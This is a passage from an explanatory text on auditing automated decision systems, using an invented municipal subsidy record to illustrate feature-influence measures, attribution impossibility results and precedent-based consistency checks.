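Features without a natural order, such as occupation, need a variant of the third and fourth steps. The auditor finds compromise proportions for the categories and moves as few people as possible to reach them. The indirect influence of feature $i$ is then

$$II(i) = \text{acc}(X, Y, f) - \text{acc}(X \setminus_\epsilon X_i,\, Y, f)$$

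where $f$ is the system, $Y$ the correct answers and $X \setminus_\epsilon X_i$ the data without the information about $i$. The symbol $\epsilon$ sets the standard for removal: no method of predicting $i$ from the remaining data may have an error rate of $\epsilon$ or less, averaged over the groups so that small groups count as much as large ones.

The municipality's record has no independent list of correct answers, so the auditor compares the new outcomes with the system's original ones, a variant that Adler and colleagues also propose. To remove income, she divides the applicants into two groups, the four with lower incomes and the four with higher incomes.

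| Rank in group | Need, lower incomes | Need, higher incomes | New need score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 6 (case 2) | 2 (case 8) | 4 |
| second | 7 (case 5) | 3 (case 4) | 5 |
| third | 8 (case 1) | 4 (case 7) | 6 |
| highest | 9 (case 6) | 5 (case 3) | 7 |

Each group has two applicants from each district, so district is unrelated to income and can stay as it is. With the new need scores, the software refuses cases 2 and 6 and grants case 4. Three of the eight outcomes change, which gives income an indirect influence of 37.5 points, although its direct influence is zero.

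These two numbers are consistent because the software never uses income, but poorer applicants do better since they tend to have greater need. That is harmless here because need is a legitimate reason for a grant. If the removed feature were race, an auditor would still have to ask which proxy carried the influence and whether the operator had a good reason to use it. Datta, Sen and Zick make a similar distinction with a moving company whose hiring software uses applicants' ability to lift heavy weights. Women may do worse under it, but lifting ability could qualify as a business necessity under US law, and gender would be much less likely to qualify.

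Adler and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 artificial cases in which one feature was the row number, a second was twice that number and a third was its negative. A decision tree trained on these cases used only the first feature. An earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which shuffles values at random, found no influence for the second and third features. When Adler and colleagues used their method to remove any one of the three, the tree's accuracy dropped from 100 per cent to between 50 and 53 per cent, close to chance.

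The census data record education twice, once in words and once as a number. With the older method, shuffling one version left a decision tree's answers unchanged for 98 per cent of people, and shuffling the other left them unchanged for 92 per cent. Adler and colleagues' method gave 65 per cent for both. A system may therefore depend heavily on education even when shuffling either version alone changes few of its answers.

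The ranking of features can also differ between systems trained on the same data. In the census data, removing age greatly reduced the accuracy of two of the three models but reduced the decision tree's accuracy much less. The three models' rankings were far more similar on data about 38,624 prisoners released from 15 US states in 1994, where the task was to predict a new arrest within three years. The number of earlier arrests, age at release and time served ranked highest for all three, and sex was among the four least important features.

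The method adjusts one feature at a time, so it may not remove all the information about an attribute such as race. Two features may each be unrelated to race while their combination predicts it, and the measured influence will then be too low. The method also needs access to the real system. In an extended version of the study, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017) could not run COMPAS, so they trained two models to imitate its risk categories. Both were 63 per cent accurate. Removing race lowered one model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the other's by 6, so such imitations are weak evidence of how much COMPAS itself relies on race.

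### Altered cases that could not occur

One weakness of replay is that redrawing a feature independently produces cases unlike any in the record. Of the municipality's 64 replays for income, 56 use a combination of need and income that no applicant had, and one gives the applicant with the greatest need the highest income. A hand-written rule treats such a case like any other, but a learned system may have had no similar training data and may respond arbitrarily. An auditor who averages many such responses may report an influence that no real applicant would experience.

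Researchers disagree over how the Shapley value should handle unrealistic combinations of features. The interventional version keeps some of a person's features and redraws the others independently, as Datta, Sen and Zick do. The conditional version draws the others only from cases that share the kept features, so that it uses only realistic combinations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum showing that the conditional version can give a large influence to a feature that is irrelevant to the model.

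For example, the software approves half of all recorded applicants but refused the one in case 5, so each version divides a difference of −50 percentage points among the three features.

| Feature | Interventional (points) | Conditional (points) |
|---|---|---|
| need | −12.5 | −20.8 |
| income | 0 | −20.8 |
| district | −37.5 | −8.3 |

Only one recorded applicant had an income of 11, and the software refused her. In the conditional version, knowing her income is therefore as informative as knowing her need, so both get the same share. District gets the smallest share, even though it made the difference between her and a northern applicant with the same need. The problem is exaggerated here because the record has only eight rows. In a longer record, many applicants would share an income, but the correlation would still give income some credit.

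The interventional version is better for an auditor who wants to know whether the software uses a feature, because the conditional version brings back the correlations she ran the software to remove. The objection about unrealistic cases is still serious for a learned system, but she can partly meet it by separately reporting the results of replays that resemble recorded cases. If an influence appears only in strange combinations of inputs, she can probably learn little from it about how the system treated real people.

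### What an attribution score can't show

Even with realistic cases, a single score per feature may not answer the question an applicant is likely to ask, which is what would have happened if her need or income had been somewhat different. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for methods with two common properties. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the system's output for this case and its average output:

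$$\sum_{j} \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever a system adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

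Suppose two systems score applicants from 0 to 100 on need alone, and both give an applicant with a need score of 7 a result of 60, when the average result is 50. Completeness requires the influences of all features to add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average, so the influence of need is +10 in both systems. But around a need score of 7, one system's results may rise with need while the other's fall, so the applicant can't tell from the +10 whether a slightly higher need score would raise or lower her result.

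The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a system might respond to a feature near a given case, such as rising and falling, and any test that chooses between them by looking only at the attribution scores. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test correctly rules out the second when the first is present. Both are worst-case values across all the systems considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no test of this kind can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

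The proof needs three assumptions. The feature must be able to take many values near the case, so the theorem doesn't cover a feature like district, which has only two. The population used for the average must include cases further away. The range of possible systems must be wide enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour further away, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet. The proof then adjusts the distant behaviour to give the score any chosen value, without changing the behaviour near the case.

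A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores revealed the direction of a feature's effect, and whether the feature mattered at all near a given case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, which is what most decision records contain. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

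The theorem still leaves an auditor several options. Scores are reliable if the system is linear, and the slope of the output at a case correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. An auditor can also answer the applicant's question directly by rerunning the case with the changes of interest, so she should keep the individual replays and not just their average. In case 5, the replays show that the applicant would have received the subsidy with a need score of 8 or 9, or with a northern address.

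A different impossibility result concerns systems that their operators retrain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Because of the Rashomon effect, two equally good models may rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same when one model replaces the other is therefore wrong about one of them. It can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

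The basic theorem assumes only that such equally good models exist, and a computer has checked the proof. For models built from many successive decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the influences of two features with correlation $\rho$, and adds a correction based on experiments. Without the correction, the correlation of −0.93 in the municipality's record would give a ratio of about 7, even though the two features are nearly interchangeable as predictors. An auditor who replays one fixed version of a system can still measure that version correctly, but she can't assume that her ranking will hold after the next retraining.

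### How many queries an audit needs

For a record of $n$ cases, giving every case every recorded value of a feature takes $n^2$ runs. That is 64 runs for the municipality's eight cases but ten billion for a record of 100,000, so auditors sample. Datta, Sen and Zick calculate that 37,000 random replays put an estimate within one percentage point of the true figure with at least 95 per cent probability, however long the record is. Computing the average influence took them about a second for most of their models and more than five minutes for the slowest.

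Guarantees about behaviour near a particular case require more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features and a system whose output can't change too steeply. An auditor testing whether changing the features by 5 per cent moves the output by more than 1 per cent needs roughly 20,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

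An auditor who only wants to know whether a system ever uses a feature needs far fewer cases. She submits pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and stops at the first pair with different outcomes. If a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs would get different outcomes, she needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs to keep the chance of missing the feature below $\delta$. For a feature that affects one pair in a hundred, about 300 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. In the municipality's record, three applicants in eight would get a different outcome in the other district, so seven randomly chosen pairs give at least a 95 per cent chance.

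Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked in *XAudit* whether an auditor would need fewer queries if the operator explained each outcome. The answer depends on the kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest case with a different outcome. For a linear system, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, one such explanation is enough to tell whether a feature affects the outcome, because the difference between the two cases is proportional to the weights, so any feature that stays the same has no weight.

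The municipality's software uses a linear rule and grants the subsidy whenever need plus 3 × North is at least 8. For case 5, the nearest successful case has a need score of 7.1, a North value of 0.3 and the same income. Only need and district have changed, so the auditor can infer that the software uses both and ignores income. But a real applicant can't have a North value of 0.3. If the software accepts only whole need scores and real districts, a southern applicant with a need of 8 and a northern one with a need of 7 tie as the nearest successful cases. An operator could give either one as the explanation, and the auditor would then learn about only one of the two features.

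Other explanations give a weaker guarantee. An operator might describe a region around the case in which the outcome stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns no more from this than from the outcome alone, but in experiments on the census data such regions cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, the operator can reveal which conditions the system checked to reach its answer. The auditor may still have to explore the whole tree, but usually finds the feature much sooner. For one tree trained on the census data, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 11 queries to find that it used gender, compared with 248 with random testing. For a larger tree that predicted credit default, they needed 54, compared with 905.

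These savings depend on honest explanations. An auditor can check the explanations by running more cases, but Yadav and colleagues find that verifying the regions can take more queries than testing without explanations, so they recommend testing without them when the operator is likely to lie. If the operator answers every query with a different model from the one in use, the auditor can't detect this from the queries alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer instead of the operator. An auditor with a decision record can also partly check for a substitute model by resubmitting the cases unchanged and comparing the results with the recorded outcomes, though a determined operator could build a substitute that reproduces them.

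## Finding decisions that contradict a stronger precedent

An auditor who can't run the system, or who suspects that the operator gave her a substitute to run, can still check whether the recorded decisions are compatible with one another. To find contradictions like the one between cases 2 and 5 in the municipality's record, she only has to know in which direction each feature counts, and doesn't need to model the software or estimate any weights.

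The method comes from research on legal precedent. From the late 1980s, the programs HYPO and CATO produced arguments about US trade secrets law by citing earlier cases, but they did not define when those cases leave a court no choice. The philosopher John Horty proposed a definition in 2011, which he called the result model. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* illustrates it with an invented precedent. A company won because it had taken security measures and the defendant had obtained its secret by deceit, even though the company had told outsiders the secret and the information was available elsewhere. A later company that can prove the same deceit and security measures, and that told nobody, has a stronger claim and must win too. But if the later defendant bribed an employee instead of deceiving the company, and the product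 could be reverse-engineered, the precedent no longer decides the case, because both differences weaken the company's claim.

Horty also proposed a reason model, in which a court states which facts decided the case and that reasoning binds later courts. Decision records seldom contain reasons, so researchers who work with data use the result model. In 2022, Prakken and Ratsma applied it to explain the output of learned systems, citing rows of the training data as precedents. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues then measured how consistent several datasets are with their own precedents.

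### Definitions and the checking procedure

A dimension order ranks the values of one feature by how strongly they favour a grant. For need, 7 ranks above 6. For income, 11 ranks above 12, because a lower income helps the applicant. The strength order compares whole cases. Case $G$ is at least as strong as case $F$ if it ranks at least as high on every feature:

$$F \preceq G \quad\text{if and only if}\quad F(d) \preceq_d G(d)\ \text{ for every feature } d$$

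Some cases are not comparable. Case 7 has more need than case 4 but also more income, so neither is at least as strong as the other.

A record forces a grant for an applicant who is at least as strong as someone who received one. It forces a refusal for an applicant who is no stronger than someone the system refused. If $C^{+}$ is the set of granted cases and $C^{-}$ the set of refused ones, then

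$$\text{grant forced for } F:\ G \preceq F \text{ for some } G \in C^{+} \qquad\quad \text{refusal forced for } F:\ F \preceq G \text{ for some } G \in C^{-}$$

An a fortiori conflict is a pair in which the refused case is at least as strong as the granted one. Two identical cases with different outcomes also conflict. The consistency percentage is the share of cases that are in no conflict:

$$\text{consistency} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{cases in at least one conflict}}{\text{all cases}}\right)$$

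An auditor can calculate it in five steps:

1. Choose the features to compare and an order for each.
2. Reverse the sign of any feature whose lower values favour a grant, so that higher is always better for the applicant.
3. Separate the granted cases from the refused ones.
4. Compare every refused case with every granted case. If the refused case is at least as high on every feature, list the pair and mark both cases.
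5. Divide the number of unmarked cases by the total.

With need and income as the features, checking the municipality's record requires 16 comparisons. The applicants in cases 4, 7 and 8 had less need than any successful applicant, so those cases can't be in a conflict. That leaves case 5, with a need score of 7 and an income of 11.

| Granted case | Need 7 or less? | Income 11 or more? | Conflict with case 5 |
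|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no (8) | no (10) | no |
| 2 | yes (6) | yes (12) | yes |
| 3 | yes (5) | yes (15) | yes |
| 6 | no (9) | no (9) | no |

Cases 2, 3 and 5 are each in at least one conflict, so the consistency percentage is 5/8, or 62.5.

Van Woerkom and colleagues introduced the term landmark for a case whose outcome no other recorded case forces. Case 3 is the only landmark among the grants because it had the weakest successful claim. It forces a grant for cases 1, 2 and 6. Case 5 is the only landmark among the refusals, and it forces a refusal for cases 4, 7 and 8. A landmark can be a mistake. Cases 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the record forces both outcomes for any applicant with a need score from 5 to 7 and an income from 11 to 15. The record forces neither outcome for an applicant with a need score of 4 and an income of 10.

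Landmarks also reduce the number of comparisons. A record of 100,000 cases with equal numbers of grants and refusals contains 2.5 billion pairs to compare. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that whenever a record forces an outcome, one of its landmarks does so. The auditor can therefore find the landmarks and compare each case only with the landmarks of the opposite outcome. This gives the correct percentage but not the full list of conflicting pairs, which she needs to decide what to repair.

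### The smallest repair

The municipality's record has three marked cases, but the software may not have made three mistakes. Removing case 5 resolves both conflicts, while removing only case 2 or only case 3 leaves one. The smallest repair is the smallest set of cases whose removal leaves no conflict, which here is case 5 alone.

An auditor can calculate this set when the record is too long to find it by inspection. She draws a graph with the granted cases on one side, the refused cases on the other and a line between every two cases that conflict. She then has to find the fewest cases that together touch every line. No fast method is known for solving this problem on all graphs, but here every line joins a grant to a refusal. For such two-sided graphs, Dénes König proved in 1931 that the smallest number of cases that touch every line equals the largest number of lines of which no two share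 a case. A set of such lines is called a matching, and computers can find the largest one quickly even in big graphs.

The repair can't be smaller than the matching, because each matched line needs a removal of its own. König's proof also shows how to pick the cases to remove. The auditor starts from every unmatched grant, follows each line to a refusal, and then follows that refusal's matched line back to a grant. She repeats these steps from each new grant until she finds no new cases. She then removes the refusals she reached and the grants she did not reach.

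In the municipality's graph, both lines end at case 5, so the largest matching has one line, for example the one between cases 2 and 5. The auditor starts from the unmatched grants, which are cases 1, 3 and 6. From case 3 she follows the unmatched line to case 5, then the matched line to case 2. She has now reached every grant and one refusal, case 5, which is the one to remove.

Reversing the decisions in the smallest repair restores consistency, just as deleting them does. If the municipality granted case 5, the eight decisions would be fully consistent.

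An auditor should report both the repair size and the consistency percentage, because a record with a very low consistency percentage may need only a small repair. Suppose a record contains 999 grants and one refusal, and the refused applicant had a stronger claim than everyone who was granted. Every case is then in a conflict, so the consistency percentage is 0, but removing the refusal repairs the record. The repair never needs more than half of the marked cases, because removing either all the marked grants or all the marked refusals is always enough, and the smaller group is at most half of the total.

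The smallest repair also does not prove which decision was wrong. If the law had required a need score of at least 8, the refusal in case 5 would have been right and the grants in cases 2 and 3 wrong, but the calculation would still select case 5. If case 3 were missing from the record, cases 2 and 5 would be the only conflicting pair, and removing either would be an equally small repair.

### How an added feature can hide unequal treatment

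So far, the comparison has used only need and income. Suppose the auditor adds district as a third feature and ranks North above South. The applicant in case 5 lived in the South, and the applicants in cases 2 and 3 lived in the North. She no longer matches or beats them on every feature, so both conflicts disappear and the record becomes 100 per cent consistent. The software's decisions are the same, but the auditor has now accepted a northern address as a legitimate reason to prefer the other two applicants.

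Treating the districts as unordered doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor would then compare applicants only within their own district, and neither district contains a conflict. To reveal the unequal treatment, she has to leave district out or rank South above North.

Each added feature is one more test that a refused case must pass before it counts as at least as strong as an approved one, so adding features can remove conflicts but never create them. An auditor who includes everything the operator recorded will therefore tend to find a high percentage of consistent decisions, and an operator who wants to look consistent has a reason to ask her to do so. Leaving out a feature that legitimately matters, such as an unrecorded condition on savings, produces conflicts between decisions that were both correct. The comparison should use every feature the stated rule allows, and no others.

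### Where dimension orders come from

The auditor can also take the orders from the stated rule, as with need and income in the municipality's record. If no rule is available, the auditor can ask experts or consult research. Van Woerkom and colleagues give the example of age in predicting crime, where criminologists agree that people become less likely to reoffend as they get older.

The remaining option is to derive the orders from the data. Prakken and Ratsma calculated each feature's correlation with the outcome, and took higher values to favour the outcome if the correlation was positive and lower values if it was negative. Van Woerkom and colleagues used the signs of logistic regression coefficients instead.

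For features without numerical values, such as occupation, both methods score each category separately and rank the categories by score. Correlation does this badly. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that a category's correlation with the outcome is limited by its size. If half of all cases have each outcome, a category that makes up a share $p$ of the cases, with $p$ no more than one half, can't have a correlation further from zero than

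$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a category with 1 per cent of the cases, the limit is about 0.10, even if everyone in it received the same outcome. Small groups therefore end up near the middle of the ranking whatever outcomes their members received. This distorted the order of racial groups in the COMPAS data.

A more serious weakness for an auditor is that orders taken from past decisions reproduce whatever the decision-maker did. In the municipality's record, a northern address is positively correlated with a grant. Either statistical method would probably rank North above South if given the district, and the conflicts over case 5 would disappear. Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that, to explain a learned system, it might be better to obtain the orders from the system itself. That makes sense for finding out how the system ranks people, but an auditor who wants to know whether the ranking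 is acceptable needs orders that don't depend on it.

A wrong order can create false conflicts and hide real ones at the same time. Suppose the auditor mistakenly assumes that less need favours an applicant. The refused applicant in case 4, with a need score of 3 and an income of 14, now seems to have a better claim than the successful applicant in case 3, with a need score of 5 and an income of 15. The two cases therefore conflict, although both decisions followed the stated rule. Case 5 no longer conflicts with any other case. The consistency percentage rises from 62.5 to 75, so a higher percentage is not evidence that the orders are right.

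### What the check finds in larger datasets

Van Woerkom and colleagues calculated the percentage for several datasets with both methods of choosing the orders.

| Dataset | Consistency, correlation | Consistency, regression | Landmarks, correlation | Landmarks, regression | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 59.2% | 95.6% | 1,259 | 6,009 | 7,010 |
| Admission | 80.2% | 91.2% | 41 | 90 | 500 |
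| Mushroom | 98.8% | 100% | 23 | 23 | 8,124 |
| Tort | 98.6% | 98.6% | 18 | 18 | 1,024 |
| Welfare | 71.1% | 48.5% | 634 | 462 | 99,988 |
| Welfare, four features | 67.3% | 66% | 10 | 5 | 32,876 |

The first three datasets come from the experiments of Prakken and Ratsma. Churn describes customers of a fictional telephone company, Admission describes applicants' chances of getting into a university, and Mushroom describes hypothetical samples of 23 species. All three are at least partly artificial, so the figures show how the method behaves but nothing about a real institution.

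Regression orders probably leave few customers in the Churn data comparable, which may explain the higher consistency percentage, since cases that can't be compared can't conflict. Van Woerkom and colleagues take the higher percentages for Churn and Admission as a sign that regression chooses better orders, but with those orders 86 per cent of the Churn cases are landmarks, which means that no other case with the same outcome forces them. In the Mushroom data, by contrast, 23 landmarks force the outcomes of all the other cases, so the 100 per cent consistency there comes from a great many comparisons. An auditor should therefore report the number of landmarks next to the percentage.

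Van Woerkom and colleagues deleted duplicate rows, because two identical cases force each other and neither would count as a landmark. Prakken and Ratsma kept the duplicates, and their percentage for Churn was slightly different. In an audit of real decisions, deleting duplicates means that a profile shared by a hundred applicants counts no more than one that occurred once.

An inconsistent record of decisions may show that an institution treated people unequally. But some datasets record events, such as whether a customer leaves a telephone company, which nobody decides on the basis of earlier customers. Inconsistency in these datasets shows that people are hard to predict. Van Woerkom and colleagues, for example, found a consistency of only 8 per cent for actual reoffending in the COMPAS data.

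### Features that do not count in one direction

The result model assumes that each feature counts in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Prakken and Sartor gave a well-known counterexample in 1998: rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but the combination may be a reason to go. Suppose someone stays at home on a cool, rainy day and goes jogging on a hot, rainy one. Under the model, the case for staying at home was at least as strong on the hot day, so the two decisions conflict even though both were reasonable.

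Data generated by a known rule can show how much this assumption matters. The rule determines every outcome, so no decision in the data is wrong and any conflict must be a false one. Outcomes in the tort dataset follow a formal version of the Dutch law on who must pay for damage. The dataset contains all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features, and the check wrongly marks 1.4 per cent of them.

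These false conflicts have a single cause. Breaking a statute can create a duty to pay for the damage, but someone who broke a statute has no duty to pay if it was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. The feature therefore counts for the duty in some cases and against it in others. Across all the combinations, a duty to pay is less common when a statute was broken, so both statistical methods treat the feature as counting against the duty. That is wrong for people whose only wrongful act was to break a statute that did protect the victim. Working through the rule gives seven such cases and seven opposite ones that conflict with them, and these fourteen cases make up the 1.4 per cent.

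The effect is much larger in the welfare dataset, which contains artificial applications for a fictional benefit that helps pensioners visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must have reached pension age (60 for women and 65 for men) and have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years. The applicant must also be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the UK and have no more than £3,000 in capital. The hospital must be less than 50 units of distance away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 units away if the patient is an outpatient.

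Distance thus helps some applicants and harms others. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.001 and its regression coefficient was −0.01, both practically zero, but the difference in sign made the two methods choose opposite orders. That reversal alone lowered the consistency percentage from 71.1 to 48.5. With the regression orders, the check marked more than half of nearly 100,000 cases, even though every one of those decisions was correct.

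When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age, sex, type of patient and distance, the result was worse than the overall figure of 66 or 67 per cent suggests, because every eligible applicant was in a conflict. A single ineligible case ranked at least as high as all of them. When they instead removed sex, type of patient and distance, and applied a correspondingly simpler rule, the record became fully consistent. Given these results, an auditor should not let the sign of a coefficient close to zero decide the order, and she should check whether the feature works in opposite directions for different people. If it does, she can compare inpatients only with inpatients and outpatients only with outpatients, using a separate order for each group.

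Van Woerkom and colleagues also used the simplified rule to fill the gaps in the record. Their software used a program for solving logical formulas to search for an applicant whose outcome no case forced. It applied the rule to that applicant, added the result as a new case and searched again. At the end, 19 landmarks forced the correct outcome for every possible applicant. An auditor with access to a system could do the same by submitting each unsettled case to it, and would learn the system's behaviour from a small number of well-chosen replays. This works only if the system responds to each feature in one direction, and the procedure may not end if a feature has no highest or lowest value.

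### The Dutch driving-licence decisions

The largest test on real decisions concerns fitness to drive. In the Netherlands, the Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether people applying for a driving licence are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the others. The office wanted software to support these experts, but government policy made it reluctant to use machine learning, because such systems are hard to explain. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken) tested whether past cases could be used to support the experts instead.

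The researchers had 30,584 decisions after removing those with obvious errors. The files recorded health problems in detail, for example eyesight in each eye on a scale from 0 to 3. Experts had often left a field empty when the applicant did not have the problem, so the researchers filled in the value most favourable to a licence. They excluded 14,741 cases from the comparison because they could not rank notes written in free text. For the other 15,843 cases, they derived orders for 123 features from correlations, and an expert from the office corrected those that seemed wrong.

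Only 54.5 per cent of these 15,843 cases were consistent. That is low for so many features, since each added feature makes conflicts less likely. The many empty fields probably explain part of it, because people without a recorded problem tie on most features, which makes them easy to compare. The 7,201 marked cases are not necessarily all mistakes, and the smallest repair would remove at most 3,600 of them.

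Nouwens and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting the experts' decisions in 7,630 test cases, slightly more than half of which the experts had judged unfit. The first two methods followed the precedents whenever these forced a single outcome. Otherwise, one always answered "fit" and the other always answered "unfit". The third method copied the outcome of the most similar past case, without using dimension orders. The fourth followed the precedents whenever these forced a single outcome and otherwise copied the outcome of the most similar case.

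| Method | Agreement with the experts | Share of "fit" predictions that were right | Share of fit drivers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents, otherwise "fit" | 69.6% | 62.2% | 96.5% |
| Precedents, otherwise "unfit" | 63.9% | 95.2% | 27.6% |
| Most similar case | 91.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Precedents, otherwise most similar case | 91.2% | 90.5% | 91.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the combined method was the most accurate, but in the paper's results the simple similarity method was slightly better. The difference arises in the 2,926 test cases where the precedents forced exactly one outcome. The published counts imply that the forced outcome matched the experts' decision in 93.7 per cent of these cases, while the outcome of the most similar case matched it in about 95 per cent. Precedents were a good guide where they applied, but they left more than 60 per cent of the test cases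 open, over half of them because of a free-text note.

Nouwens and colleagues name inconsistent past decisions as a main source of the wrong predictions. They attribute the inconsistency partly to experts deciding differently from one another. In some cases, the office's own experts later concluded that an order had been wrong, even though one of them had checked the orders beforehand. Some of the conflicts were therefore false, like those in the welfare data. The researchers consider fully automatic decisions infeasible, but staff at the office told them informally that they valued the tool for making them aware of possible inconsistencies and of changes in their decisions over time.

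A record's length also affects its percentage. A new case can create conflicts with old ones but can never resolve existing conflicts. A longer record from the same decision-maker will therefore be less consistent on average, so an auditor comparing two offices should draw equal-sized samples from their records.

### Missing values

The Dutch office could treat an empty field as good health, but in many records an empty field just means the value is unknown. In *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) replace the missing value with a set of possible values. If the precedents lead to the same outcome for every possible value, the case is stable and nobody needs to look for the missing information.

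Their example comes from a national police force that uses a simplified version of the method to classify suspicious web shops. Suppose investigators have already cleared a shop that had a fake payment option and ten complaints. A new shop has four complaints and is otherwise the same, except that no one has tested its payment option. Under the precedent, the police would clear the new shop whether or not the option is fake, so they don't need to test it.

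Checking every combination of possible values quickly becomes impractical, since six features with six possible values each give 46,656 combinations. Odekerken and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the extremes. If each feature has one best and one worst possible value, only two combinations need checking, one with all the best values and one with all the worst. But some features have several best or worst values that can't be ranked against each other, and the problem can then become as hard as some of the hardest problems in logic.

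An auditor can use the same test on a past decision. Suppose the income in case 5 were missing, but other documents showed that it was between 9 and 15. Even with an income of 15, the applicant would have had greater need than the applicant in case 3 and no higher income, so the conflict is certain. If her income could have been as high as 20, the conflict would depend on whether it was above 15, which the auditor would have to find out. A later version of the work, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024), also allows missing values in the precedents. Auditors need this extension because they compare past cases with each other, and both cases in a conflicting pair may have missing values.

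The police system is designed to keep its collection of precedents consistent. If an analyst's decision contradicts the precedents, Odekerken and colleagues let the analyst leave the new case out of the collection, remove the older cases that contradict it, or correct the facts of either the older cases or the new one. This is sensible for a tool that advises analysts, but the collection can't then be used to measure how consistently they decide, because it will always score 100 per cent. An auditor should ask for the complete list of decisions instead.

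### Which precedent should prevail

An institution that keeps its contradictory decisions needs a way to decide the next case. Horty's models were not designed to handle such contradictions. In the result model, the municipality's record both requires and forbids a grant for an applicant with a need score of 6 and an income of 13. Peters and colleagues weigh the precedents by their authority. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a court need not resolve existing contradictions but must not add new ones. Using the reason model, she proves that there is always at least one permissible decision.

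Canavotto illustrates this with people who moved abroad and want to change their tax residence. Mr A spent only one month abroad and had a permanent job there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same short stay and a permanent job, plus a bank account abroad, and she won because of the job. These two decisions contradict each other. Mr C has the same short stay and a permanent job, but he also owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because his only argument is the job, which failed for Mr A, and the house makes his claim weaker than Mrs B's. In general, her rule forbids a decision if at least one precedent defeats it and none supports it.

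If precedents support both outcomes, she suggests counting them. A decision is better than its rival if fewer precedents defeat it and at least as many support it. Applied loosely to the municipality, this rule would favour a grant for an applicant with a need score of 7 and an income of 12, because cases 2 and 3 support a grant and only case 5 opposes it. Counting has a drawback when the precedents come from software, which can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

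Courts usually resolve such conflicts by rank and date. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises the common-law principle that a higher court's decision prevails over a lower court's, and a later decision over an earlier one of the same court. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it later does so, or if the court that made it ignored a binding precedent, which lawyers call deciding *per incuriam*.

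*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) explains that these exceptions affect each other. If the overruling decision ignored a binding precedent, it had no power to overrule, and the older precedent is valid again. If a court ignored a precedent that had already been overruled, the court did nothing wrong. To establish whether a decision still counts, one has to trace the whole chain of decisions that might have bound or overruled it. The chain always ends because the record is finite and each decision can be bound only by earlier ones and overruled only by later ones, within limits that prevent the search from going in circles.

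An auditor can apply the same principle to a public office if the record shows who decided each case and when. Suppose an appeals board granted case 3 and the municipality's software refused case 5. If the board decided first, the software failed to follow a binding decision. If the software decided first, the board later replaced the earlier standard, and the municipality should reconsider the refusal.

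The answer is less clear if the same office made both decisions, because it depends on whether the office may depart from its own precedents. Lawyers do not always agree on this even for courts. The 2024 paper treats the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions except in special circumstances, while the 2025 paper treats it as not bound. For the municipality, the choice between these views determines whether a later grant that contradicts case 5 counts as a legitimate change of policy or a second error.

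## Comparing each decision with its nearest counterparts

An auditor can search for a fortiori conflicts only if she knows which way each feature counts. Features such as occupation or type of illness may have no direction, and even with good dimension orders some cases, such as 4 and 7 in the municipality's record, remain incomparable. The applicants in those two cases were still much alike, and an auditor can check whether the software treats similar applicants alike. To do this she needs a distance, a number that expresses how different two cases are.

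### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition. They describe a system by the probability with which it gives each person each outcome, and require for every two people $x$ and $y$ that

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the set of outcome probabilities for person $x$, $D$ is the gap between two people's probabilities, and $d$ is the distance between the people. If the only outcomes are granting or refusing a subsidy, $D$ can be the difference between two applicants' chances of getting it. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then differ by at most 10 percentage points in that chance.

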